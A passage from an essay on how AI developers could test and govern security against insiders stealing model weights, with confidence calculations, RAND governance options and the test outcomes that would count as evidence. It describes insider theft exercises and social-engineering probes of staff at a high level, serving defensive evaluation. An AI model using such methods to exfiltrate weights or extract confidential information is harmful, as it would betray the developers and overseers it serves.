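The nuclear programme may soon become less independent. Until now the NRC has designed the attacks, although industry groups manage the mock attackers under its supervision. After 2028 it plans to watch a single exercise that each plant runs itself. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, had asked it to stop leading the exercises. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared the new arrangement to professional wrestling, according to Habertürk's *ABD'de nükleer santrallerde komando tarzı güvenlik tatbikatları kaldırılıyor*, a Turkish news report. The NRC replied that plants already have strong security, and that conflicts of interest are less of a concern when an exercise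 is for training and is no longer a pass-or-fail test. That may be true, but outsiders also learn less from such an exercise. An AI testing programme could weaken in the same way if developers found it burdensome.

### How much twenty failed thefts would prove

Suppose that a developer runs 20 insider exercises and nobody manages to steal the dummy weights. If each attempt has the same chance s of success, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − s)^n. The highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

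s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even a 14% success rate for traitors can be tolerable if few people have access. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning traitor in a given year, the yearly chance of a theft is about 0.7% with 50 people and 34% with 3,000.

These limits apply only to the kinds of attack the testers tried. Suppose a company has blocked nine of the ten ways to steal its model. If 20 testers each pick a way at random, there is a 12% chance that all of them miss the unblocked one. A state that studied the company patiently could find it and succeed every time. Testers should therefore deliberately cover different methods, and RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights is a reasonable place to start.

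The calculation is also valid only if the attempts are independent and the system stays the same. One team may miss the same weakness in all twenty attempts. If the company rebuilds its approval system after the tenth attempt, the first ten provide little evidence about the new one. A developer that changes its software every week therefore needs to keep testing.

### Who would run the tests and see the results

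The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven American systems for enforcing security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then outlined four approaches for AI.

| Approach | Who takes part | Main checks | Penalty for failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | Every developer of high-risk models | Inspections, quarterly risk reports, government break-in tests | Fines, suspension of operations |
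| Approval for federal use | Developers that want government customers | Outside audits, scans for software flaws | Loss of approval |
| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Outside audits, scans for software flaws | Loss of the certificate |
| Self-regulation | Developers that volunteer | Optional help from government, including break-in tests | None |

Mitch and colleagues expect government standards to provide the most security but also to place the heaviest burden on companies. They think this approach offers the best chance of enforcing defences against state attackers, but Congress would have to pass a new law. They base these judgements on case studies and interviews, since nobody has tried the four approaches on AI developers and compared the results.

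The government's own break-in tests are the most useful items in the table for insider security. An audit can confirm that a two-person rule exists, but someone has to try to get around it to find out whether it works. Voluntary tests would still help, although the companies with the weakest security have the most reason to decline them.

Gekker and colleagues suggest that companies might have two weeks to fix an urgent weakness and four weeks to fix a less serious one, after which the testers would try again. They also mention the NRC inspectors who work full-time at each nuclear plant as a possible model for continuous checks.

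*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends quarterly reports, with an update within 14 days if something undermines the company's case that its internal models are safe. Companies would have to include the strongest arguments against their conclusions. Because details about insiders could help a thief, they would go to the regulator in a confidential annex. Confidentiality is sensible for access rules and monitoring methods, but it would be a pity if the public never learned how many exercises a company had run and how many had succeeded.

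Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have run insider exercises privately, but their published frameworks do not record any attempts to defeat their controls. Hacktron and Cathedral did not target model weights.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders, because defending against them would require "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". An exercise in which such an insider succeeded would therefore confirm what the company has already said. Measuring how often the insider succeeds and how long the theft takes would be more useful, because later exercises could then show whether security was improving.

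### Results that would count for each side

Optimists and pessimists about insider security should say in advance which test results would change their minds. Otherwise pessimists can dismiss every failed theft by saying the testers were weak, and optimists can blame every successful one on a missing control. Before the test, an independent auditor would have to confirm that the developer has the full set of controls, including a short access list, two-person approval, a low limit on outgoing data and monitoring that catches staged thefts.

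Suppose investigators later find out, perhaps from a defector's files, in how many of the following five years someone stole the weights. The table compares a secure developer, which has a 5% chance of theft each year, with an insecure one, which has a 50% chance.

| Years with a theft | Chance if secure | Chance if insecure | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 77% | 3% | Tractability, by 25 to 1 |
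| 1 of 5 | 20% | 16% | Almost neither |
| 2 of 5 | 2% | 31% | Hopelessness, by about 15 to 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 31% | Hopelessness, by about 280 to 1 |

One theft of model weights in five years should hardly change anyone's mind about whether insider security works, even though it would be a disaster and probably dominate the news. Repeated thefts from a developer with full controls would be strong evidence that insider security is hopeless, at least against whoever was responsible. If the developer had instead let 500 people copy its weights, the same number of thefts would show only that it should have restricted access.

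Exercises could provide evidence sooner. Pessimists would have a strong case if testers kept stealing the dummy weights by a new method after every round of repairs, or if companies kept noticing the theft only after the file had gone. If well-funded testers failed in dozens of varied attempts, and their few successes became rarer after repairs, that would strongly support the optimists. Optimists would have even better evidence if a foreign service was shown to have recruited someone with access to the weights and still failed to get them, because that case would involve a real spy and a real state. But an agency that learned of such a failure might well keep it secret.

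Ideas would need a separate test from weights. With the knowledge of a few executives, people posing as recruiters or friendly researchers could try to get staff to explain confidential methods. If they learned most of the important methods within months, even at a company with strict compartmentalisation, the pessimists would be right about ideas. If each conversation revealed only a fragment, and employees reported many of the approaches, there would be better reason to think a company can at least slow the loss of its ideas.
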